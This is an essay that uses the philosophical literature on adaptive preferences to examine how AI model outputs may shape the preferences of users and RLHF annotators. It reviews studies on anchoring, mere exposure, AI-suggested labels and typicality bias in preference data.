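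Bruckner thinks that many adaptive preferences are entirely rational, and that we can identify these by asking whether their holder would endorse them on reflection. For example, someone who can't become a concert pianist may come to love teaching music, and it would be silly to tell her that she doesn't really want to teach. In his reply to Colburn, Bruckner says he would now be more explicit that a person must reflect both on what she prefers and on how she came to prefer it. This matters because a fox who considers only whether to eat sour grapes will approve of leaving them alone, but if he also considers why he thinks they are sour, he will probably try again to reach them.

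With this addition, Colburn and Bruckner differ mainly about people who never find out where their desires came from. Both would let the woman keep a desire that survives the manager's confession. But Colburn's account implies that her desire lacks independence until she learns its origin, even if she would have kept it, while Bruckner thinks it is enough that she would have kept it. Bruckner sees signs that Colburn, who refereed an earlier version of the reply, might accept an added condition about whether the person would repudiate the preference. That would remove much of the disagreement and improve Colburn's account, since it is hard to see what the woman loses if learning the truth would not have changed her desire.

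Endorsement is an unreliable test because people can endorse almost anything. A person might approve of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, although nobody can act consistently on such preferences. Requiring her to know everything about every alternative would rule out such mistakes, but then hardly any preference would pass. The dutiful wife may sincerely approve of her obedience after thinking about it for years, because her upbringing also taught her how to think about it.

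Talking to other people may improve someone's preferences, but it isn't guaranteed to. Elster considers the proposal, which he associates with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that citizens should improve their preferences through public discussion until they all agree. He answers that members of a minority often conform just to escape the discomfort of disagreeing. He thinks unanimity is a reason to look at how people came to want the same thing.

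### Whether adaptation is the real problem

Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that this whole debate focuses on the wrong feature. He claims that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are bad, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are bad.

Two invented cases make this plausible. One woman had no school near her village, so she stopped wanting to learn to read and is content never to have learned. Another lives next to a school that would take her, but her father convinced her as a child that reading is bad for women. Her preference didn't adapt to a missing option, yet it seems just as poor a guide to her interests. The music teacher's preference did adapt to one, and nothing seems wrong with it. So we can't tell whether a preference deserves suspicion by whether it adapted to a missing option.

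Elster could accept part of this. He never said that adaptation was the only way to lose autonomy, and he thought manipulation was worse. Dorsey's claim still matters, because the fact that a preference adapted isn't a complete reason to discount it. One also has to say what went wrong, such as a false belief or an influence the person would reject. But adaptation can be a useful warning sign if it often comes with such faults.

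Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person when judged from one point in her life and unobjectionable when judged from another. The argument relies on transformative experiences, which change people so deeply that they couldn't have known beforehand what they would come to care about.

Suppose a young woman wants to be a surgeon, but her country bars women from medical school. She marries, raises a family, and by fifty cares far more about her family and garden than she ever cared about surgery. She would now be horrified to have missed this life, though at twenty she would have been horrified to learn that she would come to want it. If what is good for her depends on what she cares about, her preference for this life seems bad for her judged by what she cared about at twenty, and good for her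 judged by what she cares about at fifty.

It isn't obvious that her preferences at either age should take priority, because she didn't know what family life was like when she was younger and never found out what being a surgeon was like. The ban on women in medical school was wrong even if she ended up happy. But her limited experience at both ages is a reason not to override what she wants now in favor of what she wanted thirty years ago.

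### Deprivation

Much of the literature on adaptive preferences is about people who have long been very poor or oppressed. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter on LibreTexts, compares this work with Elster's account. Elster describes a mental process in which a person unconsciously rejects a desire because leaving it unfulfilled is painful. Writers on deprivation are often more concerned with whether people's satisfaction exceeds what their circumstances warrant.

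The economist Amartya Sen often illustrates this mismatch with a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so they were unlikely to have been that much healthier. Sen argues that they rarely reported poor health because they had learned to expect little. A government that used these answers to decide where to send doctors would have given priority to the widowers.

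Sen prefers to ask what people are actually able to do and be, such as whether they can be well nourished or move about freely. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has developed this *capability approach* into a list of central capabilities that every society should secure for its citizens. She describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their lives. They then began to protest and demand better services.

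These women don't fit the fable very well, as Nussbaum saw. The fox wanted the grapes and then gave up on them, but people who have been deprived since birth may never have had the desire, so there may be no earlier preference to restore. Elster's reversal test doesn't fit them well either. Discussion changed what the women wanted before anyone had improved the water supply, so by his standards they seem to have learned something. Nussbaum's list avoids these difficulties because she can call malnutrition bad without knowing the history of anyone's desires, but she has to defend the list to people who disagree with it.

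She thinks some adaptation is fine. Children who wish they could fly like birds eventually drop the idea, and are probably better off for it. She objects to adaptation only when it makes people accept the lack of something important.

Another philosopher, Serene Khader, gives a more cautious account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). Khader is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably change after reflection and in better conditions. She doesn't assume that people with such preferences lack autonomy. A woman who gives her husband the best food may not believe that she deserves less; she may have weighed her options carefully and judged this the best one, because she depends on his income and can't risk angering him.

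If so, lecturing her about her worth would be a mistake, since she may not be mistaken about it. An income of her own would help more, and it would also show whether she wanted to eat less or was just being prudent.

### Three tests

These arguments supply three tests for a preference with a suspect history.

The first is whether limits on a person's options, or her beliefs about those limits, explain what she prefers (*cause in the option set*). The best evidence comes from restoring the options and seeing whether the preference reverts. When that isn't possible, Elster offers weaker evidence. If a person knows she is free to do something and free not to do it, necessity can't explain why she wants to do it. If she wants many things she can't have, her desires don't generally shrink to fit her options, so adaptation is less likely in any one case.

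Colburn's work offers a test for *covert* influence on a person's preference. The influence is covert if she couldn't know the true explanation of her preference without it ceasing to be the explanation. One way to check is to tell her. If she replies that she already knew, or that of course this is why she wants it, the influence wasn't covert. If she is surprised and finds a new reason for the old preference, it was covert, though the preference may now be unobjectionable.

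A preference passes the *reflective endorsement* test if she approves of it, or would approve, after thinking about its content and origin. This test comes closest to letting her decide for herself, but it is also the easiest to pass for bad reasons.

The tests can disagree, as four of the cases above show.

| Case | Cause in the option set? | Covert? | Endorsed on reflection? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
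| The fox | Yes | Yes | Probably not, once he considers why he thinks the grapes are sour |
| The woman in the cinema | No | Yes | Depends on whether she has other reasons to want ice cream |
| The Stoic who learns to want less | Yes | No | Yes |
| Friedman's dutiful wife | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

The Stoic's limited options caused his preference, but nothing seems wrong with it, so failing the first test alone isn't enough to condemn a preference. The wife approves of her wish to be dutiful, but her approval may have the same source as the wish. One can apply the first two tests to her approval too, by asking whether it depends on her having no other way to live and whether she would still approve if she saw that it did. The most reliable way to find out is to give her a real alternative, with enough time to get used to it, and then ask her again.

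## Six ways a model's outputs can shape a preference

An AI model's outputs can change people's preferences in at least six ways. They can crowd out the alternatives, make one style familiar, or pull a judgment towards a suggested answer. They can also persuade people, teach them something, or leave them unable to manage without help. Only crowding out works like the fable of the fox and the grapes, in which the fox decides he doesn't want the grapes because he can't reach them.

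A model's outputs can probably shape preferences in other ways too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats preferences as things people build through interaction. It cites research showing that people come to like an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no strong preference beforehand. An annotator who makes hundreds of close calls may develop some preferences just from having to choose.

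### An option that never appears

Suppose an annotator starts the job liking plain, well-written prose. At work she sees only pairs of model answers, and none of them is written that way. This annoys her for a few weeks, and then she stops minding. When a colleague shows her an answer that a doctor wrote by hand, she finds it thin and amateurish.

This is sour grapes in Elster's sense if she changed her mind because the option was missing. But she has also read thousands of model answers and hardly any human ones, so human writing may look strange to her now.

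The timing of any change in her taste might separate these explanations. Just giving her human answers again wouldn't, because reading them would make them familiar again. The developer could instead announce that annotators will soon be able to reject both answers and ask for one by a human writer. If her old taste returns as soon as she hears this, before she has read anything new, the lack of options was suppressing it. If it returns only after weeks of reading, familiarity is the better explanation.

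### The usual style feels right

The annotator who now prefers bulleted sleep advice may like the lists simply because she has seen so many, even though plain prose is still easy to find. Psychologists call this the *mere-exposure effect*, the tendency to like something more because we have encountered it before.

*Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) reported the classic experiments. Zajonc had 72 people read unfamiliar "Turkish" words aloud, some once and others up to 25 times. He then told them the words were adjectives and asked them to guess, on a seven-point scale, how good or bad each word's meaning was. He varied which words each person read often, so he could compare ratings of the same word at different levels of exposure. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had read them more often. To rule out practice at pronouncing the words as the cause, he repeated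 the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at, for about two seconds each time. The effect appeared for all but one of the characters.

Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 exposure to 10 raised them about as much as going from 10 to 100 would. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words, which people had already seen perhaps a thousand times. If formatting works the same way, the annotator's taste changed most in her first weeks of using a chatbot, and another few hundred comparisons will hardly affect it.

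Later work found limits to this effect. Liking often rises with repetition and then falls again. The magazine *The Psychologist* reported on a study of faces that found no effect. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that liking depends on how often people see a thing compared with everything else around it. In one of their experiments, people saw certain items nine times and the rest either less often or more often. People liked the items they saw relatively often, and the absolute number of showings made no significant difference. The researchers also found that repetition raised liking only for items they had presented as words with pleasant meanings. The annotator's taste for lists may therefore depend on what share of her reading contains them, and repetition alone probably won't make her like answers she finds bad.

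There is a little evidence about machine-written text in particular. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, a 2025 study of AI writing tools, found that daily users were more comfortable reading generated text than people who used such tools less often. (*Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* made this comparison after the fact, and people who like machine text probably use the tools more.)

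Whether familiarity is a covert influence depends on whether the annotator thinks she is reporting a taste or judging which answer is better. She can happily say that she likes lists because she is used to them. But she can't sincerely judge a list to be the better answer while believing that only familiarity makes her think so. Colburn suggests comparing a person's own explanation of a commitment with the one an outside observer would give. She would say that she chose the list because it is clearer, while an observer might say that she chose it because she has read ten thousand lists. Since developers usually ask annotators which answer is better, this difference matters even if her taste for lists is harmless.

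Telling her about the effect may not remove it. Mrkva and Van Boven describe a theory that exposure works best when people don't notice it, because they then mistake ease of reading for liking. But they also describe more recent studies, which suggest that the effect may be smaller or absent when people are unaware of the exposure.

### A suggested rating

Another annotator rates pairs of answers from 1 (A is much better) to 8 (B is much better). Her screen shows a model's suggested rating of 7. She would have given the pair a 4, but she gives it a 5 and thinks she judged it for herself. This is *anchoring*, in which a person's judgment shifts towards a value or answer they saw first.

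*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known demonstration. The researchers spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the wheel's effect.

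People can also anchor on their own half-finished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. For 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 the median guess was 2,250, and for the same numbers in ascending order it was 512. The right answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results and found a large average anchoring effect, even after allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. It also found signs that the effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number, when people have incentives to be accurate, or when researchers try to correct the bias. So Tversky and Kahneman's finding that paying people for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring may not hold in general.

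A number that happens to be nearby seems to have little effect on people's estimates. FORRT's *Seemingly incidental anchoring*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed attempt in 2020 to show that numbers in people's surroundings affect the prices they estimate. The same experiment found strong ordinary anchoring, and the researchers concluded that people have to think about the anchor explicitly for it to affect them.

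An annotator whose job is to confirm or change a suggested rating has to think about it, so she is open to anchoring. Unlike the number on the wheel of fortune, though, the suggestion may contain real information about the answers. If the model is usually right, moving towards its rating is sensible, and she could openly give that as her reason. The influence is covert only if she believes the judgment is hers alone. Either way, the developer gets a less independent opinion.

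Anchoring may also create no lasting preference. If the tool stopped showing suggestions, she might go straight back to giving such pairs a 4.

### Being persuaded

A retired teacher asks a chatbot whether to have a knee operation. He likes straight answers, so he complains when the chatbot describes a range of outcomes. The chatbot explains that the operation helps some patients a lot and others hardly at all, and that a flat yes would hide what he most needs to ask his surgeon, which is how much it is likely to help him. He agrees, and from then on he prefers medical answers that include the uncertainty.

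If someone asks him why his preference changed, he'll repeat the argument, and an observer would give the same explanation. The chatbot caused the change, but he can examine the reasons for it, and he would probably approve of how it came about.

This depends on whether he heard a fair case. If the chatbot left out the best reasons for giving a straight answer, he thinks he weighed both sides when he heard only one. If he knew that, he could no longer trust his conclusion on the grounds that he had weighed both sides, so the influence would be covert after all. His approval wouldn't count for much either until he had seen the missing arguments and still agreed.

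### Learning from the model's code

A programmer asks a model for small pieces of code, and each one comes with tests, short programs that check whether the code works. She deletes the tests as clutter until one catches a mistake that would have charged customers twice. After tests have caught a few mistakes, she prefers code that comes with them, whoever wrote it.

By Elster's reversal test, she has learned something, because she would still want tests if she lost access to the model. She can also see for herself that the mistake was there, so her evidence doesn't depend on the model's opinion.

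Expertise can change people's taste in prose too. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared readers who had graduate training in creative writing with college-educated general readers. The trained readers strongly preferred passages by human experts to passages from a model that had only been prompted, while the general readers rated the model's writing higher for quality. After the researchers trained the model further on authors' complete works, the trained readers preferred its passages too, so they hadn't simply been hostile to machine writing. People who take writing degrees may have had different tastes to begin with, but plausibly they had also learned to notice things that other readers missed.

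### Needing the whole script

A man who makes a history podcast starts by asking a chatbot for outlines and criticism, and writes the scripts himself. When he is busy, he asks for a complete script, and after a year he asks for one every time. Writing from an outline has become slow and unpleasant for him, so he now prefers answers that give him a complete script.

People who find writing hard may be most at risk. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research finding that students who had enjoyed writing before using AI tended to add their own thinking to its output, while those who had struggled were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale. If they do this regularly, they will get less practice than other writers, even though they need it more.

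The podcaster has fewer options in one sense, since he can no longer easily write a good script alone, but he lost that option by not using it. His case is closer to Elster's account of addiction than to the fable, because he wants more of what he has. If he also started telling people that writing their own scripts is a waste of time, that part would be sour grapes.

He can openly say that he wants complete scripts because he is out of practice, and keep wanting them for that reason.

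It is harder to say whether the podcaster endorses it. Kanwal and Tran distinguish several layers of preference, including people's short-term wants and their longer-term sense of who they are. The podcaster has an episode due on Thursday, so he is glad to have the script. But if he started the podcast because he wanted to be a writer, he may regret what has happened.

Their formal version of reflective endorsement judges a whole course of events by the preferences a person has at the end of it. If the podcaster eventually stops caring about writing, he will have no regrets, so the standard is easiest to meet when he is most dependent. It would be better to ask him after he has spent a couple of months writing his own scripts again.

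### The three tests applied

The table below gives the most likely verdict for each case under the three tests from the discussion of adaptive preferences.

| Case | Cause in the option set? | Covert? | Endorsed on reflection? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Narrowed options:** the annotator who never sees human answers | Yes. She stopped wanting plain prose because she couldn't choose it | Yes. She thinks human answers are poor and doesn't see that their absence is why | Probably not, once she can choose them again |
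| **Familiarity:** the annotator who likes bulleted advice | No. She can still read plain prose | Yes, if she mistakes what is familiar for what is better | Depends on whether lists also help her |
| **Anchoring:** the annotator with a suggested rating | No. She can still give any rating | Yes, if she thinks she judged alone | Probably not, if her job is to give an independent opinion |
| **Argument:** the retired teacher | No. He can still ask for a straight answer | Usually not. He can repeat the reasons | Usually yes, if he has heard the other side |
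| **Learned discernment:** the programmer | No. She can still get code without tests | No. She knows which mistakes the tests caught | Yes |
| **Dependence:** the podcaster | Partly. He has lost the skill to write easily alone | Usually not. He knows he is out of practice | Divided. It saves him time, but he wanted to write |

The term "adaptive preference" fits the first case well but only partly fits dependence. A developer who checked only for missing options would miss the problem with familiarity and anchoring, which is that people misunderstand why they chose as they did.

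Treating all shaped preferences alike would also be a mistake. A developer who discarded the programmer's preference for tests because a model had shaped it would lose the judgment of someone who now knows more about good code. But giving every shaped preference full weight would mean counting a half-copied rating as an independent human opinion. Kanwal and Tran likewise argue that AI influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so the task is to work out which kinds are acceptable.

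### When learning and familiarity work together

A preference will often have more than one of these causes. After a year, the programmer likes tests partly because they catch mistakes and partly because code with tests has come to look like proper code to her. Her vote for the tested version doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

A developer could try to find out by giving her three versions of the same code: one with no tests, one with real tests, and one with dummy tests that look right but pass whatever the code does. She needs enough time to notice the difference. Suppose she chooses real tests over no tests 80% of the time, and dummy tests over no tests 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gaps are 1.39 and 0.41. About 0.98 of the first gap then comes from what the tests do, and 0.41 from the presence of something that looks like a test. If this split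 is right, she should choose real tests over dummy ones about 73% of the time, which the developer can check.

Familiarity may not account for all of the 0.41. She might reasonably guess that code with tests comes from a more careful author, or she might have liked how it looked before she used the model. To tell these explanations apart, the developer would need her choices from before then, or the choices of similar programmers who hadn't used the model.

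Repetition can also be how people learn what is good. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (*How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, 2013) repeatedly showed people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and Thomas Kinkade, whose work many critics despise. People liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly, but this didn't happen with Millais's. As a rough test of quality, the researchers suggest that repeated exposure should make people like bad art less and other art more.

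A fall in liking is better evidence here than a rise. People rated Zajonc's characters more favorably after seeing them often, even though the characters had no hidden merits to discover. Meskin and colleagues considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings as bad art in a follow-up experiment, but decided against it because they had started to like the paintings. They may have discovered that the paintings were good or just got used to them.

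Comparing features that a person has seen equally often is more informative. If the annotator is sick of emoji after a year of chatbot answers but still likes numbered steps, mere exposure can't easily explain the difference, and the steps probably have some merit.

The three tests come out differently for different parts of the programmer's preference. No option was missing. She knows why she wants tests that work, and would still want them after seeing the results. Her liking for dummy tests was probably covert, and she would probably give it up. But familiarity may have helped her to learn. If she stopped deleting tests because they had begun to look normal, they had more chances to catch her mistakes. Bruckner's distinction between what starts a preference and what sustains it applies here, since she now has a good reason to want tests even if she first kept them out of habit.

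## Evidence from annotators

There is strong evidence that a model's suggestions change people's labels while the suggestions are on the screen, and decent evidence that annotators favor answers in a familiar style. These findings are easy to confuse with a third claim, that years of reading chatbot answers have lastingly changed what annotators like, even when they see no suggestion. None of the studies discussed here tests that claim.

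### When the screen suggests an answer

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested suggestions on 410 annotators, who made over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Each annotator read about 20 excerpts and ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Getting back to normal" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt.

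A control group worked without suggestions. A second group saw a list of labels that GPT-4 had chosen, under the words "Suggested tags", and a third saw the list under "Suggested tags from AI". For a fourth group, the screen highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance. The annotators who saw suggestions could ignore them.

The researchers then calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that the human crowd had also chosen. They used three definitions of a crowd choice, which differed in how many of the five annotators had to agree. Each range below covers the results from the three ways of showing suggestions.

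| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators agreed unanimously most often when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. In another group, annotators saw suggestions from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 and chose 65% of them by simple majority, 53% with four votes and 30% unanimously.

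Majority voting probably makes the effect of suggestions look larger than it is for any one annotator. As a rough calculation, suppose five annotators decide independently and each ticks a given GPT-4 label 45% of the time. A majority will then tick it about 41% of the time. If suggestions raise each annotator's rate to 70%, the majority's rate rises to 84%. Developers combine votes to cancel out individual errors, but voting amplifies the effect of a suggestion that pushes everyone the same way.

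Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The majority figures for all three presentations, including the one with the disclosure, lie within six points of each other. Annotators also found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew the source. An annotator can know that a suggestion came from AI without knowing how much it influenced her, so a "from AI" label may not be enough to protect annotators' judgments from covert influence.

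GPT-4's suggestions didn't save annotators time. They spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, with small to medium effects, but they did no better on questions that checked their understanding. A partial replication with conversations from Boston also found that suggestions saved no time and that most self-ratings improved.

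If a developer uses the assisted labels as an answer key, the model appears much more accurate even though its own labels haven't changed. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted crowd and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Testing a different model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Llama agreed with GPT-4 (0.62) more than with unassisted people (0.44).

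The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to contain. Without them, the crowd found only four excerpts in which someone had based a decision about vaccination on data, making this the rarest of the personal motives. With GPT-4's list on the screen, the crowd found 19, and the motive tied for second most common.

None of this shows that the assisted labels were worse. Someone who has to consider 20 boxes will overlook some, and a suggestion may remind her of a label that applies. The researchers also say that suggestions may teach newcomers how to do the task. Because the task is so subjective, there is no independent answer key to check the labels against. The annotators were crowdworkers without special expertise, and they were labelling themes rather than choosing between two chatbot answers.

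Suggestions can also change which categories people come up with. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), which Schroeder and colleagues cite, analysts listed the topics in a set of texts. Those who had seen a model's list produced different lists from those who hadn't. Similarly, a preference annotator might learn from a model's critique what to look for in an answer, and keep looking for it in the next comparison even if the critique is hidden.

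An annotator can also get suggestions without the developer's knowledge by pasting both answers into her own chatbot. In these experiments, the researchers supplied the suggestions, so the results can't show how often paid annotators do this. If she reads the chatbot's verdict before making up her mind, the New York results are a reasonable guide to what could happen. If she simply copies it, the record contains no human preference. Even a conscientious annotator may consult a model by accident. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) told annotators to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and a Google search may now show a machine-written summary at the top of the results.

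### Changing stated preferences on purpose

Any method of learning from preferences relies on an assumption about how people choose, and a wrong assumption leads to wrong conclusions from their choices. Researchers usually look for a better assumption, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the assumption.

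The experiment used a simple game in which a delivery van drives around a grid. Most moves subtract one point, picking up a coin adds one, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants learned these values, then saw pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long, and said which path they preferred in each pair.

People can judge such paths by different rules. Suppose one van picks up a coin while driving away from the destination, and another picks up nothing while driving towards it. After three moves the first van has lost two points and the second has lost three, so the first has the better *score so far*. But the first van now has to drive back, so its best possible final score is lower. Someone who judges by *lost opportunity*, meaning how far a path falls short of the best one available, will prefer the second. (The researchers call these rules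 partial return and regret.)

The researchers tried three ways of pushing people towards one rule or the other. The first was to display the relevant numbers next to each path, without telling people to use them. The second was to teach people a rule and have them practise it with feedback. In one version of this, people switched to an unfamiliar game before the real comparisons. The third was to change only the question, for example from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The table shows the share of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

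| What the researchers did | People per group | Score so far | Lost opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught the rule, then switched games | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The two small falls in the last column are not statistically significant, while all the increases are. People already tended to judge by lost opportunity, which left less room to push them further towards that rule. The researchers also suspect that learning the harder rule and then a second game tired people. In a later version of the game with random events, they changed the question to encourage one rule, but this moved people significantly towards another. A developer who rewords a question may therefore shift the answers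 without knowing in which direction.

Most of these groups were tiny, and the researchers excluded many people for failing attention or comprehension checks, including 33 of 60 in the first experiment on wording. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. The effect of displaying the numbers is more reliable, because it was large and those groups were bigger.

The point values never changed, so the researchers describe their work as changing how people *express* preferences, not what they value. A survey supports this reading. It asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those who had learned to use the score so far averaged 4.2, though they had followed that rule in about three quarters of their choices. Those who had learned the other rule averaged 6.3. So someone's recorded preferences can shift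 by 20 percentage points even though she has doubts about the rule behind them. This influence wasn't covert, since she knew which rule she was following.

People may also vote strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool in which people changed their decisions because they believed they were training an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgments to teach it a norm. An annotator who likes bulleted lists might therefore vote against them because she thinks chatbots use too many, and her vote would reflect what she wants the model to learn rather than what she likes to read.

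Ordinary features of the job have similar effects. Hosking and colleagues had one group score answers by whatever criteria they liked, while another first checked each answer for a list of errors, such as repetition and factual mistakes. The second group's overall scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared people's ratings of text and audio, found that raters given two answers one after the other strongly favored the second.

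### A liking for predictable text

Style can affect judgments even when nobody draws attention to it. Hosking and colleagues told several models to answer either cautiously or assertively, then checked a sample of the answers themselves. They found factual errors in more of the assertive answers (24.6%) than the cautious ones (12.5%), but crowdworkers reported errors in fewer of the assertive answers (2.2%, compared with 7.1% of the cautious ones).

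Annotators probably rely on style partly because checking substance is hard work. Ghafouri and colleagues write that people under time pressure may judge by superficial features, and that when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, they may judge it by whichever aspect stands out. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on the screen so that 300 annotators had to reveal it with the mouse as they read. The annotators were especially likely to skip the later parts of answers, so a promising opening may stand out and count for more than a developer would want.

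Preferring a style isn't necessarily a mistake, though. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, notes that the influence of style is hard to separate from users' genuine preferences. Someone who finds a confident tone reassuring may have good reason to enjoy reading the answer, even if the tone is a bad reason to believe it.

To estimate how much annotators favor familiar text in general, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used the predictions of base models, which haven't yet gone through post-training. A base model assigns a probability to every next word or piece of a word, so the average log probability across an answer measures how predictable the answer is. The researchers then split the reward that people's judgments imply into parts:

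reward = true usefulness + α × predictability + noise

If α is zero, predictability has no effect on people's preferences, but if α is positive, they favor the more predictable of two equally useful answers, a tendency the researchers call *typicality bias*.

The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α, which measures the strength of this tendency, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time. The estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49 when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted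 for differences in correctness.

A win rate of 59% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35 under the Bradley-Terry formula. With the same starting point and β as in the sleep example, a chatbot trained on that gap would end up giving the more predictable of two equally useful answers about 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality bias breaks ties in this way when many answers are equally good, which would help explain why a chatbot that could tell many jokes about coffee keeps telling the same one.

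The finding fits the mere-exposure effect, which the researchers cite as one reason for the bias. But they didn't measure what any annotator had read, and instead used a base model's predictions as a stand-in for familiarity. Because a base model learns from text of every kind, the text it predicts well is conventional but doesn't necessarily sound like a chatbot. An answer that opens with a compliment and puts an emoji in every heading may be very familiar to a chatbot user, even though a base model may give it a fairly low probability.

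Annotators may also have had good reasons to prefer the predictable answers, even though the pairs were matched on correctness. One of two equally correct answers can be easier to follow, and clear writing is often conventional.

The age of some of the data is another reason for doubt. The researchers checked four more preference datasets against five base models, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. OpenAI published one of the datasets, a collection of human judgments of summaries, in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Another contains GPT-4's judgments, so it isn't evidence about people. The lowest rates are barely above chance, so the pattern in any one dataset may be weak. But if the annotators of 2020 favored predictable text, they didn't learn to do so from ChatGPT. Chatbots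 may even have learned a conventional style because people already liked it.

A better test would measure how much an answer sounds like a chatbot. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) used a measure that comes close. It compared how predictable a story was to a model before and after the model was trained as an assistant, using two families of small open models. A story that became more predictable after training resembled what the model had learned to write. Mostly the same stories became more predictable in both families, which suggests that the measure picks up a common chatbot style. Researchers could apply it to human votes. If reading chatbots shapes taste, people who read a lot of chatbot text should favor the answer that scores higher, even when both answers are equally predictable to a base model.

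Nik Khah and Bahreini studied language models as judges. Training made the models' stories about 24% more predictable in one model family and 7% to 9% more predictable in the other. But when the same models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point, and the data rule out growth of more than about five points. This shows that producing a lot of text in some style doesn't necessarily create a preference for it, but it isn't evidence about annotators, because people don't learn the way small language models do.

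### Whether past reading has changed anyone's taste

To show that chatbots have changed annotators' taste, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or compare people who read different amounts of chatbot text for reasons unrelated to their taste. None of these studies does either. Schroeder and colleagues compared people who saw suggestions on the screen with people who didn't, so we don't know whether someone who has worked with suggestions for a month would label differently once the suggestions are removed. Zhang and colleagues found a pattern in people's choices but had no record of what those people had read.

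The closest thing to evidence of a lasting change is an experiment in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues switched games. People who had learned to judge delivery vans by the score so far then judged spaceships the same way, although the new game had different point values. So a way of judging can carry over to new material. But the researchers had taught the rule explicitly and tested it immediately afterwards, which is very different from an annotator slowly coming to like headings.

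Researchers could start by asking annotators how often they use chatbots, in addition to the race, gender and age that participants reported in the mouse-tracking study. They could then compare heavy and light users. A difference could still come from who chooses to use chatbots, as in the earlier study of AI writing tools.

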